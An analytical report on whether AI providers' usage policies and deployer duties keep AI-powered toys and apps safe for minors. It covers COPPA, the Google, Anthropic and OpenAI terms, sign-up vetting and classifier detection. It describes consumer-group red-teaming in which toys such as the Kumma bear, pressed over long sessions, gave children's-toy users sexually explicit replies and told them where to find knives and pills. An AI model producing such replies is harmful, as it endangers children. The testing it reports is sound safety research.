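# Can usage policies passed down to deployers keep AI models appropriate for minors?

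## How an AI model reaches a child, and who is responsible at each step

Providers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that make general-purpose AI models and sell other firms access to them. Deployers are the companies or people that build products on those models, such as homework apps or talking toys, though providers usually call them "developers". The contract for access binds the deployer to the provider's usage policy, a set of rules on permitted and forbidden uses of the models. Those rules commonly require the deployer to protect minors, meaning anyone under 18. This is a delegated duty, meaning that the provider writes it and the deployer must carry it out. At least one other company, often a shop, and usually a parent stand between the provider's rules and the child.

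### From OpenAI's model to a teddy bear

In 2025 the Singapore toymaker FoloToy was selling Kumma, a $99 stuffed bear that ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A child holds down a button in the bear's paw and talks. In a toy of this kind, software turns the speech into text, and the product sends the text to the model through an API, the connection that carries a deployer's requests to a provider. The product usually also sends a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before the user speaks, such as to play a cheerful bear and avoid adult subjects. The model returns a reply, which the toy plays through its speaker.

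In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested the toy bear Kumma and two other toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. Early in a conversation, the bear tended to offer a little information on a mature topic and then change the subject. It also named places to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In longer sessions, some lasting an hour, its replies became sexually explicit and introduced practices the researchers had not mentioned. The testers were adults who kept pressing the bear on these topics, and they concede that a child is unlikely to phrase such questions as they did. Because the toys' answers varied from one attempt to the next, the results show what the bear could say but not how often it would say it.

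When Murray and colleagues asked OpenAI about children's products, the company pointed to its usage policy, which requires deployers to "keep minors safe". OpenAI also confirmed that it permits no users under 13 on any of its models, which is hard to reconcile with supplying a toymaker. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* argues that the deployer is best placed to deal with a product's risks because it controls the product's design, its users and the flow of content. This seems partly right, since OpenAI receives lines of text, while FoloToy knows that it is selling a teddy bear. But a deployer may lack the skill or the will to act, and FoloToy, unlike some competitors, did not even claim on its website to have robust guardrails.

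Retailers could also check the product. In December 2026 Amazon removed AI toys by Miko, Curio and several other brands, and it now requires brands to get approval before listing such toys, according to Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* adds that sellers had listed the toys for ages three and up. Walmart told Giella that it blocks connected children's toys that lack the certification it requires. These retailer checks would not have caught Kumma in 2025, since Murray and colleagues found it on sale on FoloToy's own site. State law can cover direct sales too. California has passed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain chatbot toys for children under 16, which takes effect in January 2027. New York has passed a five-year moratorium for toys aimed at children 12 and younger,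 which takes effect in February 2027. Both states chose to ban these products temporarily rather than rely on the delegated duty.

The next step is the parent, who had few ways to judge or control what the bear said. FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma and offered no transcripts of a child's conversations with it. A parent could type in some background about the child, but Murray and colleagues saw no effect on the bear's replies. A parent could also use FoloToy's website to choose a different model. When a model from the French company Mistral was selected, the bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, along with a warning not to play with matches alone. A parent who picks another model changes which provider's usage policy applies to the toy, most likely without realising that such a policy exists. The product can also change without any action by the parent. Pendley (2026),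 in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in the November sales may be different by February.

Some deployers use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the provider's servers. The provider then sees no messages and has no account to close. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the PIRG findings (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*). FoloToy was later still advertising OpenAI models, although OpenAI said the suspension remained in force. Outsiders cannot tell whether FoloToy's claim was false, whether it had opened an account under another name, or whether it was running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the three possibilities that Landymore lists in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

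Sometimes an outsider cannot identify the deployer. Stan (2026) reports in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* that an AI plush toy for three-year-olds, tested by the BBC, answered a question about sex with a reply meant for a self-harm crisis, and that nobody could find out who makes it. The provider might still be able to trace the maker through its billing records, but a parent, a shop or a regulator has no one to hold responsible.

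### What the model says, and what happens to the data

Content protection, which covers what the model says to a minor, is easy to confuse with data protection, which covers what companies do with the minor's words, voice, face and location. A product can do well on one and badly on the other, as the toys in the PIRG tests did.

Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the AI model of the same name, refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. But it recorded everything nearby whenever it was on, and it interrupted the researchers' own conversation several times. Curio's privacy policy names four outside companies that may collect or hold a child's information, including OpenAI and the AI company Perplexity. Kumma had by far the worst content, but it recorded only while someone pressed its paw, which Murray and colleagues consider the safest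 way for a toy to listen. However, they could find no document from FoloToy on what it did with the recordings. Miko 3, a small robot for ages five to ten, referred most sensitive questions to a grown-up, but its maker reserved the right to store biometric data for up to three years.

Both problems appeared again in later tests. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, judged 27% of the AI toy outputs it examined inappropriate for children and found that the toys collected voice recordings, transcripts and behavioural data. Giella reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests, some toys still gave sexually explicit information or potentially dangerous advice, and one took photographs even though testers had turned on the setting that should have prevented it.

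The two protections can also conflict, because supervising content better tends to result in more parties holding more data about children. Curio keeps transcripts for 90 days, apparently so that parents can read them, and parents need some such record to know what a toy has been telling their child. A provider also has to process a child's words to check messages for sexual or dangerous content.

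### What COPPA covers

In the United States, the main law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It protects children under 13 and places duties on operators, the companies that run a website, app or other online service and collect personal information through it. *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) summarises the law's broad definition of personal information, which includes contact details, audio and visual recordings, precise location, and persistent identifiers. These identifiers are codes, such as a phone's serial number, that allow a company to recognise the same user over time. A toy's recording of a child's voice is clearly covered by the definition.

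COPPA applies to operators of child-directed services, meaning services aimed at children under 13. To decide whether a service is child-directed, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency in charge of COPPA, considers its subject matter, language, animated characters and advertising, along with evidence of the audience's actual and intended ages, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The operator's own label does not settle the question. According to the FTC, COPPA also applies to a general-audience service once its operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13.

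An operator that the law covers must publish a privacy policy, notify parents directly and, with limited exceptions, obtain verifiable parental consent before it collects any data. Consent is verifiable if the method used to obtain it gives reasonable assurance that the person consenting is the child's parent. The rule prescribes no single method, but an operator that discloses data to third parties such as advertisers needs a reliable one. Reyes and colleagues list payment systems, signed forms and phone calls as examples. FoloToy did not ask Murray and colleagues for any consent before they could talk to Kumma, either straight from the box or after they set it up online.

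COPPA also divides responsibility along the supply chain, but differently from a usage policy. A legal summary on Mondaq explains that the operator of a child-directed service is strictly liable for data that other companies collect through it, even if the operator collects none itself. An outside company, such as an advertising network whose code sits inside a children's app, is liable only if it has actual knowledge that the service is child-directed. The FTC says a company can gain that knowledge when the operator tells it, when one of its own representatives recognises that the service is child-directed, or when a concerned parent writes to it. App stores are mostly exempt, because the law excludes platforms that "merely offer the public access to someone else's child-directed content".

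An advertising network that is unsure whether a site is directed at children may ordinarily rely on the operator's specific assurance that it is not. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's summary of FTC guidance, an operator does not give that assurance merely by accepting a standard clause in the network's terms of service. The guidance concerns advertising networks, and whether it applies to an AI provider that processes a toymaker's conversations is a separate question. It is still relevant to duties that companies pass down by contract, because regulators have already rejected the idea that standard terms settle whether a service's users are children.

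COPPA regulates how companies handle children's data, but not what a model says to a child. FoloToy could have obtained consent from every parent and deleted every recording within seconds, and its bear could still have given the same replies. The law's consent requirement also doesn't cover users aged 13 to 17, whom providers' usage policies count as minors. The duty that providers pass down to deployers therefore has to cover what a model says to a child, since privacy law does not.

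### The links that have to hold

For a usage policy to protect a minor in a given conversation, several things have to go right.

1. The rule covers the product. OpenAI told Veltman that its rules apply to every developer using its API. They have no hold on the same bear once it runs on another company's model.
2. The provider knows that the product serves minors. Without that knowledge it cannot ask for extra safeguards or watch the account more closely.
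3. The deployer builds safeguards. OpenAI supplies some tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether deployers had to use them, or did.
4. The deployer can tell which users are minors. A toymaker can assume a child. The maker of a general chatbot app cannot, and even a toy for ages 3 to 12 needs to treat a toddler and a twelve-year-old differently. Grok and Miko 3 had an age setting; Kumma had none.
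5. The safeguards work, in long conversations as well as short ones.
6. Someone finds the failures and corrects them. In Kumma's case a consumer group bought the bear and talked to it. None of the three toys could alert a parent when a worrying subject came up.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how quickly such a chain weakens. It assumes that the rule covers the product, and it leaves out the correction of failures, which comes only after the harm. Four links remain: the provider's knowledge, the deployer's safeguards, the identification of minors, and the performance of the safeguards in conversation. If each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases. The provider can also train the model to refuse some requests by default, whatever the deployer does. If these refusals catch half of the remaining 34%, protection rises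 to about 83%. Halving the failure rate of all four links instead, from 10% to 5%, would raise protection to about 81%.

In practice the links are not independent, and not every link has to hold for a child to be protected. A conscientious deployer may protect children well even if the provider doesn't know they are using the product. More often, one careless company causes several links to fail at once. FoloToy set no user age, asked for no consent, published no data policy, gave parents no transcripts and sold a bear whose limits failed. Clustered failures like these raise the average above 66%. If all four links always failed together, all four would hold 90% of the time. But the other 10% of cases would be products with no working protections, and the higher average would not help the children who own them.

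The model's default safeguards, which serve as the backstop, can fail in the same conditions as a product's own limits. OpenAI has acknowledged, in a statement that Murray and colleagues quote, that a model's safety training can degrade in long conversations, which is also where Kumma's limits failed. A more basic weakness is that providers set the defaults largely with adults in mind. A frank answer about sex may be appropriate for an adult, but the model will give a five-year-old the same answer unless the system prompt or the conversation reveals the user's age.

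## What providers' policies require of deployers who serve minors

The big providers disagree on whether deployers may build products for minors. Google forbids it on its Gemini API. Anthropic and OpenAI allow it on conditions. Anthropic mostly recommends safeguards, while OpenAI mostly lists harms that deployers must not cause.

### Google's ban

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) requires deployers to be at least 18. They may not use Gemini models in a website, app or other service that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" anyone under 18.

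The first half of that test resembles COPPA's idea of a child-directed service, with the age limit raised from 13 to 18. It clearly covers a talking bear or a homework app for schools. The second half is much broader because it also covers services that aren't aimed at children but will attract some anyway, such as a general chat app or a game. Writing "adults only" into such an app's terms doesn't exempt its maker if teenagers are likely to use it regardless. Google does not explain how likely their use must be, and a strict reading would rule out a large share of consumer apps. Google seems unlikely to intend that, so deployers with a general audience have to guess whether the clause applies to them.

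Because Google expects no minors to use these products, its terms contain no instructions for protecting them, and a toymaker that ignores the ban gets no guidance on how to make its product suitable for children. Each deployer decides which safety settings suit its product, although Google may review products that use less restrictive settings.

### Anthropic's "must" and "should"

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for every user and a few extra ones for particular uses. Products serving minors "must comply with the additional guidelines" on Anthropic's support site and with all applicable laws. The guidelines are worded less strictly. Organisations whose products minors use directly "should" add safety features suited to the product, which "may include, but are not limited to" age verification, content filtering, monitoring and reporting, and educational material for the minors. If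 Anthropic supplies a child-safety system prompt, deployers "should" use that too. In its guidance for developers, Anthropic describes the guidelines in one sentence as safeguards that it "requires" and in the next as "a range of possible measures".

A strict reader could argue that the policy's "must" turns every "should" in the guidelines into a duty. Even then, the duty would be to add some safety features, since the kinds listed are only examples, so a toymaker with a crude word filter and a page of safety tips could claim to have complied. A more lenient reader could argue that a firm complies with a recommendation by considering it.

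The last paragraph of the guidelines favours the looser reading. There Anthropic calls the measures "safety recommendations" and says it may ask a deployer that has not adopted them to do so if the deployer has a "high violation rate". A deployer that then fails to adopt them, or whose violation rate stays high, may lose its account. Anthropic gives no figure for a high rate. The rate presumably counts messages that break the usage policy, not missing safeguards, so a toy with no age check and no filter might never prompt a request if few of its conversations registered as violations. Anthropic's promise to "periodically audit" deployers might catch such a toy, but Anthropic does not specify how often or how it will conduct these audits.

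Deployers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, obey COPPA and similar laws, and follow the rules that apply to everyone. But Anthropic would struggle to show that a deployer had broken the guidelines merely by launching without age verification, or without any other single measure on the list. Anthropic could still act against the deployer, because in its usage policy it reserves the right to warn, restrict or cut off anyone it suspects of a violation. The vague wording therefore causes Anthropic few problems, but it leaves conscientious deployers unsure when they have done enough and parents unable to name a safeguard that the product was required to have.

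The rules for all users may well protect children more than the guidelines do. Anthropic forbids sexually explicit content and "erotic chats" for everyone, so the Kumma bear's worst conversations with testers would have broken its policy even if the user were an adult. Telling a user where to find kitchen knives probably would not have broken it, because that information is harmless to most adults. Deployers have only the guidelines to follow for material of that kind, and these mention "inappropriate or harmful content" without explaining what that means for a four-year-old or a fourteen-year-old.

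### OpenAI's list of harms

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, lists prohibited harms instead of required safeguards. Nobody may use the company's tools to endanger a person under 18. Deployers may not expose minors to "age-inappropriate content, such as graphic self-harm, sexual, or violent content", shame their bodies, or promote unhealthy dieting to them. The policy also bans promoting dangerous challenges or age-restricted goods to minors, and "underaged sexual or violent roleplay".

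This text replaces a sentence that forbade any use of the services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" minors. In its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), OpenAI presents the change as a clarification. That seems fair, since at least the ban on age-inappropriate content is older. Landymore reports that OpenAI had already cited that ban when critics asked about toys.

OpenAI moved to an "outcomes-based approach" in October 2022, according to the policy's changelog, and its rules on minors fit that description. A deployer breaks them when an explicit answer reaches a fifteen-year-old, however good its filters are, but having no filters is not itself a violation. The rules are more specific than Anthropic's guidelines about what must not happen and less specific about how to prevent it. The list also seems to be aimed at teenagers. OpenAI puts it under a heading about teens' use of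 its products, and dieting, dares and age-restricted goods are mostly teenage risks. A small child is in more danger from matches and plastic bags, which only the general ban on endangering minors would cover.

OpenAI's services agreement, in its May 2025 version, also forbids customers to let minors use its services without the consent of a parent or guardian, but it sets no minimum age. FoloToy didn't ask for consent, so it would have broken this clause with every child whose parents had not agreed in some other way. Buying the bear might count as consent, since the clause doesn't require consent to be verifiable, as COPPA does.

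OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* were stricter about young children and barred customers from sending the company "any personal information of children under 13". A toymaker could hardly have complied, even with a toy that sends only text, because a young child will eventually tell the toy her name and where she lives. The May 2025 agreement leaves the clause out. OpenAI's terms for apps that run inside ChatGPT include a similar clause, but they don't cover a toy that reaches the model through the API.

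OpenAI also publishes advice whose legal force is as unclear as that of Anthropic's guidelines. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require API customers to use the API in accordance with the company's documentation. OpenAI's developer pages include *Build with child safety in mind*, which deals mainly with child sexual abuse material and recommends, for example, matching uploaded images against databases of known material. But OpenAI calls these recommendations "a starting point, not legal advice or a universal standard of care". Even if the page counts as documentation that customers must follow, most of it only suggests things to consider.

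The same facts can lead to different results under the three sets of terms.

| Product | Google (Gemini API) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking toy for four-year-olds | Bans it | Permits it, subject to the guidelines | Permits it with parental consent |
| Homework app for ages 14 to 17 | Bans it | Permits it, subject to the guidelines | Permits it with parental consent |
| General chat app with no age check | Bans it if minors are likely to use it | Permits it; unclear whether the guidelines apply | Permits it, but minors need parental consent |
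| Lesson-planning tool that only teachers use | Permits it | Permits it; the guidelines concern direct use by minors | Permits it |

General chat apps are the hardest case for all of these policies. Anthropic's usage policy refers to products "serving minors", and the maker of a general app may honestly believe that it serves adults. But in its guidance for developers, Anthropic applies the guidelines to any product that "allows minors to interact directly with our models", which would include every app that is open to anyone. OpenAI's consent clause has a different gap, because a deployer can't ask for a parent's consent unless it knows that a user is a minor, and the clause doesn't tell it to find out.

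### Stricter rules for the providers' own chatbots

Several providers let deployers serve children who are too young to use the providers' own products. Anthropic restricts its consumer services to adults, yet its guidelines for deployers set no minimum age. Landymore writes that Meta and xAI, like OpenAI, bar children under 13 from their chatbots, but that these limits seem not to apply when another company builds the product. Synnistry's *The Most Popular AI Toys Aren't Made for Kids* lists the same minimum age for the Chinese provider DeepSeek. In *AI is not a Toy*, the campaign group Public Citizen complains that most of the models in AI toys come from companies that don't accept users under 13.

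The mismatch affects both who gets access and how much protection minors get. According to *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, OpenAI's own products predict users' ages, give teenagers a separate experience with additional safeguards, and show them no advertisements. OpenAI's usage policy does not require deployers to do any of this, although the company publishes ready-made teen safety policies that they can adopt. A fifteen-year-old may therefore get these protections in ChatGPT but not in a homework app that runs on the same model.

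A model may be safe in some children's products even if the provider's own chatbot has a high minimum age. The maker of a reading tutor, for example, can restrict it to discussing the story and may know that every user is seven, whereas a general chatbot will discuss almost anything. But the age limit does suggest that the provider has not itself adapted the model for young children. OpenAI has protections for teenagers that a deployer could copy, but a company that admits nobody under 13 has no chatbot for five-year-olds that a toymaker could learn from.

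### Is the deployer best placed to protect minors?

Anthropic's argument that deployers are best placed to handle their products' risks has some force. One model may power a reading tutor for six-year-olds and a biology revision app for seventeen-year-olds, and a rule strict enough for the tutor would stop the revision app from explaining contraception. A provider that wrote rules for each product would have to know about all of them, and it would still learn of new features after the deployer did. Anthropic also tells developers that the right design for a child safety programme depends on a platform's size, features and jurisdiction.

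R.J. Cross, who leads this research at PIRG, objects that the firms given this duty may be unfit to carry it out. In Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), Cross points out that the models in these toys were designed for adults and that AI companies "leave it up to unvetted third parties" to make them safe. "Unvetted" refers to PIRG's test of the sign-up process, in which only Anthropic asked whether the planned product was for minors. Cross told Landymore that it makes no sense for companies without a child-safe chatbot of their own to let "anyone with a credit card" build one from the same technology. OpenAI used to vet deployers by requiring them to register their applications, but in November 2022 it switched to automated and manual monitoring for violations.

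Anthropic and Cross are partly talking about different tasks. A toymaker knows that its customer is four years old, and it can decide whether the toy should discuss anything beyond animals and bedtime. It is much less able to find out how the model behaves an hour into a conversation, or to retrain it when it behaves badly. The provider can do both, and it can learn from failures across thousands of products. So Anthropic's argument supports asking deployers to supply their users' ages and to limit what the product does, but it gives much less support to letting each deployer choose its own safety standard.

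PIRG's second round of toy tests, summarised by Daily Voice, gives some idea of how much deployers vary. Alilo, which makes a talking bunny sold for children as young as three, promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after PIRG's 2025 tests, but in 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. A stuffed panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. By contrast, FoloToy's bear, Kumma, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. This suggests that a small toymaker can produce a safer toy, at least after a public scandal and a suspension by its provider. It is weaker evidence that FoloToy deserves the credit, since a newer model might have improved the bear without much effort from the company.

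### What an outsider can check

A parent or researcher who suspects that a product breaks its provider's terms first needs to know who the provider is. A toy's box usually shows that it is for children, but may not show which model it uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but the disclosure need not identify Anthropic, Claude or the model. Cross told Landymore that it is in the public interest for people to be able to find this out.

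Google's rule is the easiest to check once the provider is known, because any toy for four-year-olds that runs on the Gemini API breaks it. Anthropic's guidelines are the hardest to check. Outsiders can see whether an app asks for a birth date, but not its monitoring or its violation rate, and the guidelines contain no commitment to publish the audits. OpenAI's list falls in between. A tester can talk to a toy and record whether it produces explicit content, as PIRG did, but an hour without any is weak evidence of how the toy will behave later.

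That kind of testing may break providers' rules. OpenAI lists "unsolicited safety testing" among the uses it prohibits. Anthropic forbids users to bypass its models' safeguards without its permission, and it applies its usage policy to the end users of other companies' products. Read literally, these clauses would cover a consumer group that spends an hour getting a toy bear to say something inappropriate. Providers have a reason for such rules, since an attacker and a tester can send identical messages. But the rules also give providers contractual grounds to object to testing by the people who have done the most to expose unsafe toys.

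OpenAI's services agreement gives third parties no right of action, so a parent who finds a violation by a toymaker can report it but can't enforce the consent clause against the company. The agreement also makes the customer "solely responsible" for judging whether the model's output is appropriate for its product.

The provider may not see much of how a deployer treats minors either. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their users' messages out of its abuse-monitoring logs if they ensure that those users follow its policies. A company that makes products for children has better reasons than most to want as few copies of its users' conversations as possible. If OpenAI approves the company's request, it has fewer records to check how the company treats those children.

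### Sales through cloud platforms and resellers

Many deployers buy access to a model from a cloud company or another reseller and never deal with the provider directly. Anthropic addresses this most clearly, applying its *Usage Policy* to customers who reach Claude "through cloud providers and authorized resellers", so on paper a toymaker has the same duties whichever way it buys. Under the guidelines for minors, a deployer that breaks the rules can lose its account, but a cloud customer's account is normally with the cloud company. Anthropic would presumably need that company's help to identify the toymaker and cut it off.

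Google's ban on services for minors may not cover every product that runs on Gemini. The ban is in the Gemini API terms, which Google says do not govern direct use of its cloud platform, where customers have separate contracts. Whether a Gemini-based toy breaks the ban therefore depends on which Google service its maker uses, and a buyer could not tell that from the toy.

OpenAI's services agreement allows sales through resellers, whose order forms become part of the contract. If the documents conflict, the order form takes precedence and the usage policies rank last. A policy update doesn't affect an order form that the customer and OpenAI had both signed before OpenAI announced the update, unless the change is needed to comply with the law. A large firm with a long contract could therefore spend months under the previous rules on minors, while a small firm that signed up online accepts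 the new ones by continuing to use the service. Copies of a policy can also be out of date. The cloud platform Databricks has hosted in its documentation a version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* with the old wording about exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors.

Since November, OpenAI has required companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. Using the models to power an application's features does not by itself require approval. The rule therefore applies to a firm that resells access to software developers, but not to one that puts the same model into a teddy bear.

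### A ban compared with conditional permission

A provider that bans services for minors has less to prove when it enforces its policy. If Google learns that a toy for four-year-olds runs on the Gemini API, it can close the account without examining any conversations. Under its guidelines, Anthropic would first look for a high violation rate and then ask for safeguards. OpenAI would need evidence of a harmful exchange or of missing parental consent.

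The ban in the terms has not kept some companies from advertising the forbidden use. According to Landymore, PIRG found at least five AI toys online that were advertised as using Gemini. Some of those claims may be false, and some of the toys may reach Gemini through Google's cloud platform under other terms. The count is also not a measure of how well the ban works, because it leaves out any firm that read the ban and dropped its plans.

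A ban also gives companies that ignore it a reason to hide that their products are for children. Daily Voice reports that a coalition of child safety groups found many Amazon listings that promoted AI toys for children as young as three while showing age settings of 16 to 18. Nothing links those settings to the providers' terms, and sellers may have chosen them for other reasons, but a deployer under a ban has an incentive to mislabel a children's product in the same way. If a provider instead permits children's products on certain conditions and asks deployers who their users are, a toymaker can admit that its users are four years old without losing access, and the provider can then send it safeguards or watch its account more closely.

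A toymaker that Google turns away can build the same bear on OpenAI's models or on an open-weight model. Google's ban would then keep Gemini out of the toy, but the child's safety would depend on the model that replaced it.

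## Whether providers know who is building for minors, and what they do about violations

Banning children's products or setting conditions for them can do little until the provider knows which deployers are building them. The provider can ask when a deployer signs up, or work it out later from the messages that pass through the API. If it finds a violation, it needs a penalty that the deployer can't easily get around.

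### An invented toymaker signs up

In March 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund published *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, by R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich, which tested the sign-up stage. The researchers posed as a new company and applied for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, they called the company "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", so anyone who read the application could have guessed that it planned to make AI toys.

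Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked the researchers "no substantive vetting questions" and required only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how they intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News report, identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It leaves Meta out of its list of providers that did no vetting, which explains why some accounts count three such companies and others four.

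Anthropic's question did not keep the bear off its platform. That isn't necessarily a failure, since Anthropic permits products for minors, but a customer who answers yes should at least see the extra guidelines. Anthropic asks organisations to agree to them, but according to NBC News Clone, people who sign up as "individuals" never see them. An Anthropic spokesperson told NBC that deployers must use age-appropriate guardrails, but a small toy maker could sign up as an individual and never see that requirement.

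PIRG tested only whether providers would give a developer access. Its simulated bears never went on sale, and a prototype that only adult researchers use arguably doesn't break even Google's ban, which covers services that minors are likely to access. The test also didn't show whether a provider would have noticed a month of traffic from thousands of bears. Its evidence about access is fairly strong, though. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, but a company's sign-up form is likely to be much the same for every new customer, so we can learn a good deal from one attempt at each provider.

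### What a question at sign-up could achieve

Most providers don't ask deployers whether they are building for minors, perhaps partly because a dishonest toymaker could lie. But the question would at least tell the many deployers who are careless but honest that special rules exist. If a deployer did lie, the provider could close the account for that alone, without having to show that the toy had harmed anyone.

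Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they want to make a product for children. Without a list, the provider can't warn these customers when it finds a fault in a model, or test their products before others do. Park (2026), PIRG's president, objects to AI companies leaving child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about". A list would reduce that ignorance, though it wouldn't make those companies competent.

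Checking every developer by hand would be expensive, and OpenAI stopped registering applications in 2022, but checking toymakers would be a much smaller job. *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 found more than 50 kinds of AI toy on Amazon's American site and almost 30 on its British one. A provider could buy and test that many products in a few weeks. There are far more children's apps, and general chat apps that happen to attract teenagers are even harder to identify, so such a review would cover the youngest users best.

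Shops such as Amazon have begun approving AI toy brands in advance, which most providers do not do. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told Giella that a few toys had already "slipped through the cracks", and that it was unclear how Amazon would decide which brands to approve. Amazon has an easier task than a provider, because a seller who wants to reach parents has to describe the product as a toy, while a provider sees only an account name and a stream of text.

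Even a retailer's check can miss an obvious case. Walmart requires certification for connected toys, yet it was among the retailers that sold the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a $159.99 plush cat for children aged three and up, until NBC reporters who had bought one told the company that it had described sexual violence and mass killings. Walmart, Target and Macy's then announced that they would remove it, and Amazon followed, Antipov reports. The cat may have been certified, or Walmart's controls may have failed to catch that it wasn't.

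### Toys that claim to run on a famous model

PIRG also searched for toys whose sellers named the model inside. It found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's systems and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's, along with some whose sellers named Anthropic or xAI. These figures can't be added together, because some toys were said to use both OpenAI and Google. Press accounts give the total as "over 20" or "more than two dozen", depending on whether they count only the OpenAI claims or all of them.

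da Costa treats the claims as fact and describes the toys as powered by ChatGPT. There are good reasons to be more careful. Some sellers misspelt the names of OpenAI's products, NBC News Clone notes, which a genuine customer would be less likely to do. "ChatGPT" is a name that parents recognise, so a toymaker using a cheaper model gains by borrowing it. A listing can also be out of date, since a company can change models without changing the box.

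The count may be too low for a different reason. In a January 2026 letter to toy companies, Fairplay (2026) complained that the companies are "not transparent enough about what specific models they're using". The count includes only toys advertised as using OpenAI's models, so it misses any whose maker doesn't name the model. The true number of toys running on OpenAI's models could therefore be well below 20 or well above it.

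Google's figure is smaller than OpenAI's but more awkward for the company, because Google bans such toys on its Gemini API. OpenAI permits toys and may have known about all 20 in its count. Its figure casts doubt on whether it could name those customers if asked.

Providers could settle many of these doubts themselves. A provider's employee could buy the toy, say an unusual sentence to it, and search the provider's logs for that sentence a minute later. A match would identify the account that sent it. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the logs.

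### What a classifier can see

OpenAI responded to PIRG's test by saying that it has strict policies, takes action against deployers that break them, and runs classifiers "to help ensure our services are not used to harm minors". A classifier is a separate model that scores the user's messages or the main model's replies for each kind of content it looks for, such as sexual material, self-harm or violence. If a score passes a threshold, the provider can block the reply or record it for review. A lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also flags more harmless ones.

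Most of these labels don't depend on who is listening. A classifier would need information that the product is a toy before it could flag directions to the kitchen knives.

The system prompt, which reaches the provider with each request, often shows whether a product is for children. A provider could run a classifier over system prompts to get a rough list of the children's products on its platform, even if it had asked nothing at sign-up. OpenAI has not told PIRG or the press whether it does this. The method would miss deployers that wrote vague instructions, but vague instructions for a children's toy are themselves a reason for concern.

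The best public evidence on detection comes from Kumma, FoloToy's talking bear. It had sexually explicit conversations with PIRG's testers while running on GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. Classifiers detect this sort of content most easily, yet OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had reported the results. OpenAI's classifiers may have missed the conversations, or they may have flagged them without anyone acting in time. A few sessions by a few researchers are a tiny share of OpenAI's traffic, so the company might have noticed the same failures in hundreds of homes. But outsiders also discovered the failures of the Pixie-Paw and of the plush toy that the BBC tested.

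### Finding one bad toy among a million conversations

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters whose account the messages come through. Suppose a toy has 10,000 conversations a day, and 100 of them (1%) turn sexually explicit. The provider's classifier catches 95% of explicit conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

If the toymaker has its own account, the provider sees about 145 flags a day, of which 95 are real. The flag rate is about 1.4%, almost three times the 0.5% that a harmless product would produce. A reviewer who read a handful of the flagged conversations would soon see the problem.

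Now suppose the toymaker buys access from a reseller whose account carries a million conversations a day, and none of the other customers' conversations are explicit. The provider gets about 5,095 flags, fewer than 2% of them correct. The toy raises the reseller's overall flag rate from 0.50% to 0.51%, which nobody would notice, even though the children hear the same replies as before.

Very small deployers are hard to spot even when they have their own accounts. A toy with the same faults and 200 conversations a day would produce about three flags a day, compared with one for a harmless toy, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Over a month the difference would show, at about 87 flags against 30, but by then children would have had about 60 explicit conversations.

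OpenAI's developer documentation describes a partial remedy, the safety identifier, which is a stable code for each end user that the deployer sends with that user's requests. OpenAI recommends making the code by scrambling a username or email address, so it can tell users apart without learning who they are. If one person keeps trying to extract forbidden material, OpenAI can act against that person without affecting the deployer's other users.

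Safety identifiers suit a platform with a few abusive adults better than they suit a toy. If a toy bear is faulty, flags would build up against the code of a child who has merely talked to it for a long time, even though the product is at fault and the child needs protecting. The code doesn't show the user's age. And if a hundred children each have one bad conversation, no single code stands out. To find the toy, the provider would need a product identifier that every reseller in between passes on. A safety identifier may also count as a persistent identifier under COPPA, which would make it a child's personal information.

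### Middlemen, missing records and downloaded models

A supply chain can keep a model provider from knowing who is building for minors, and the Alilo bunny is an example. Alilo had advertised the toy as running on an OpenAI model, and PIRG found in December 2025 that the toy discussed sexual topics. OpenAI told the technology site Ars Technica that month that it had no direct relationship with Alilo.

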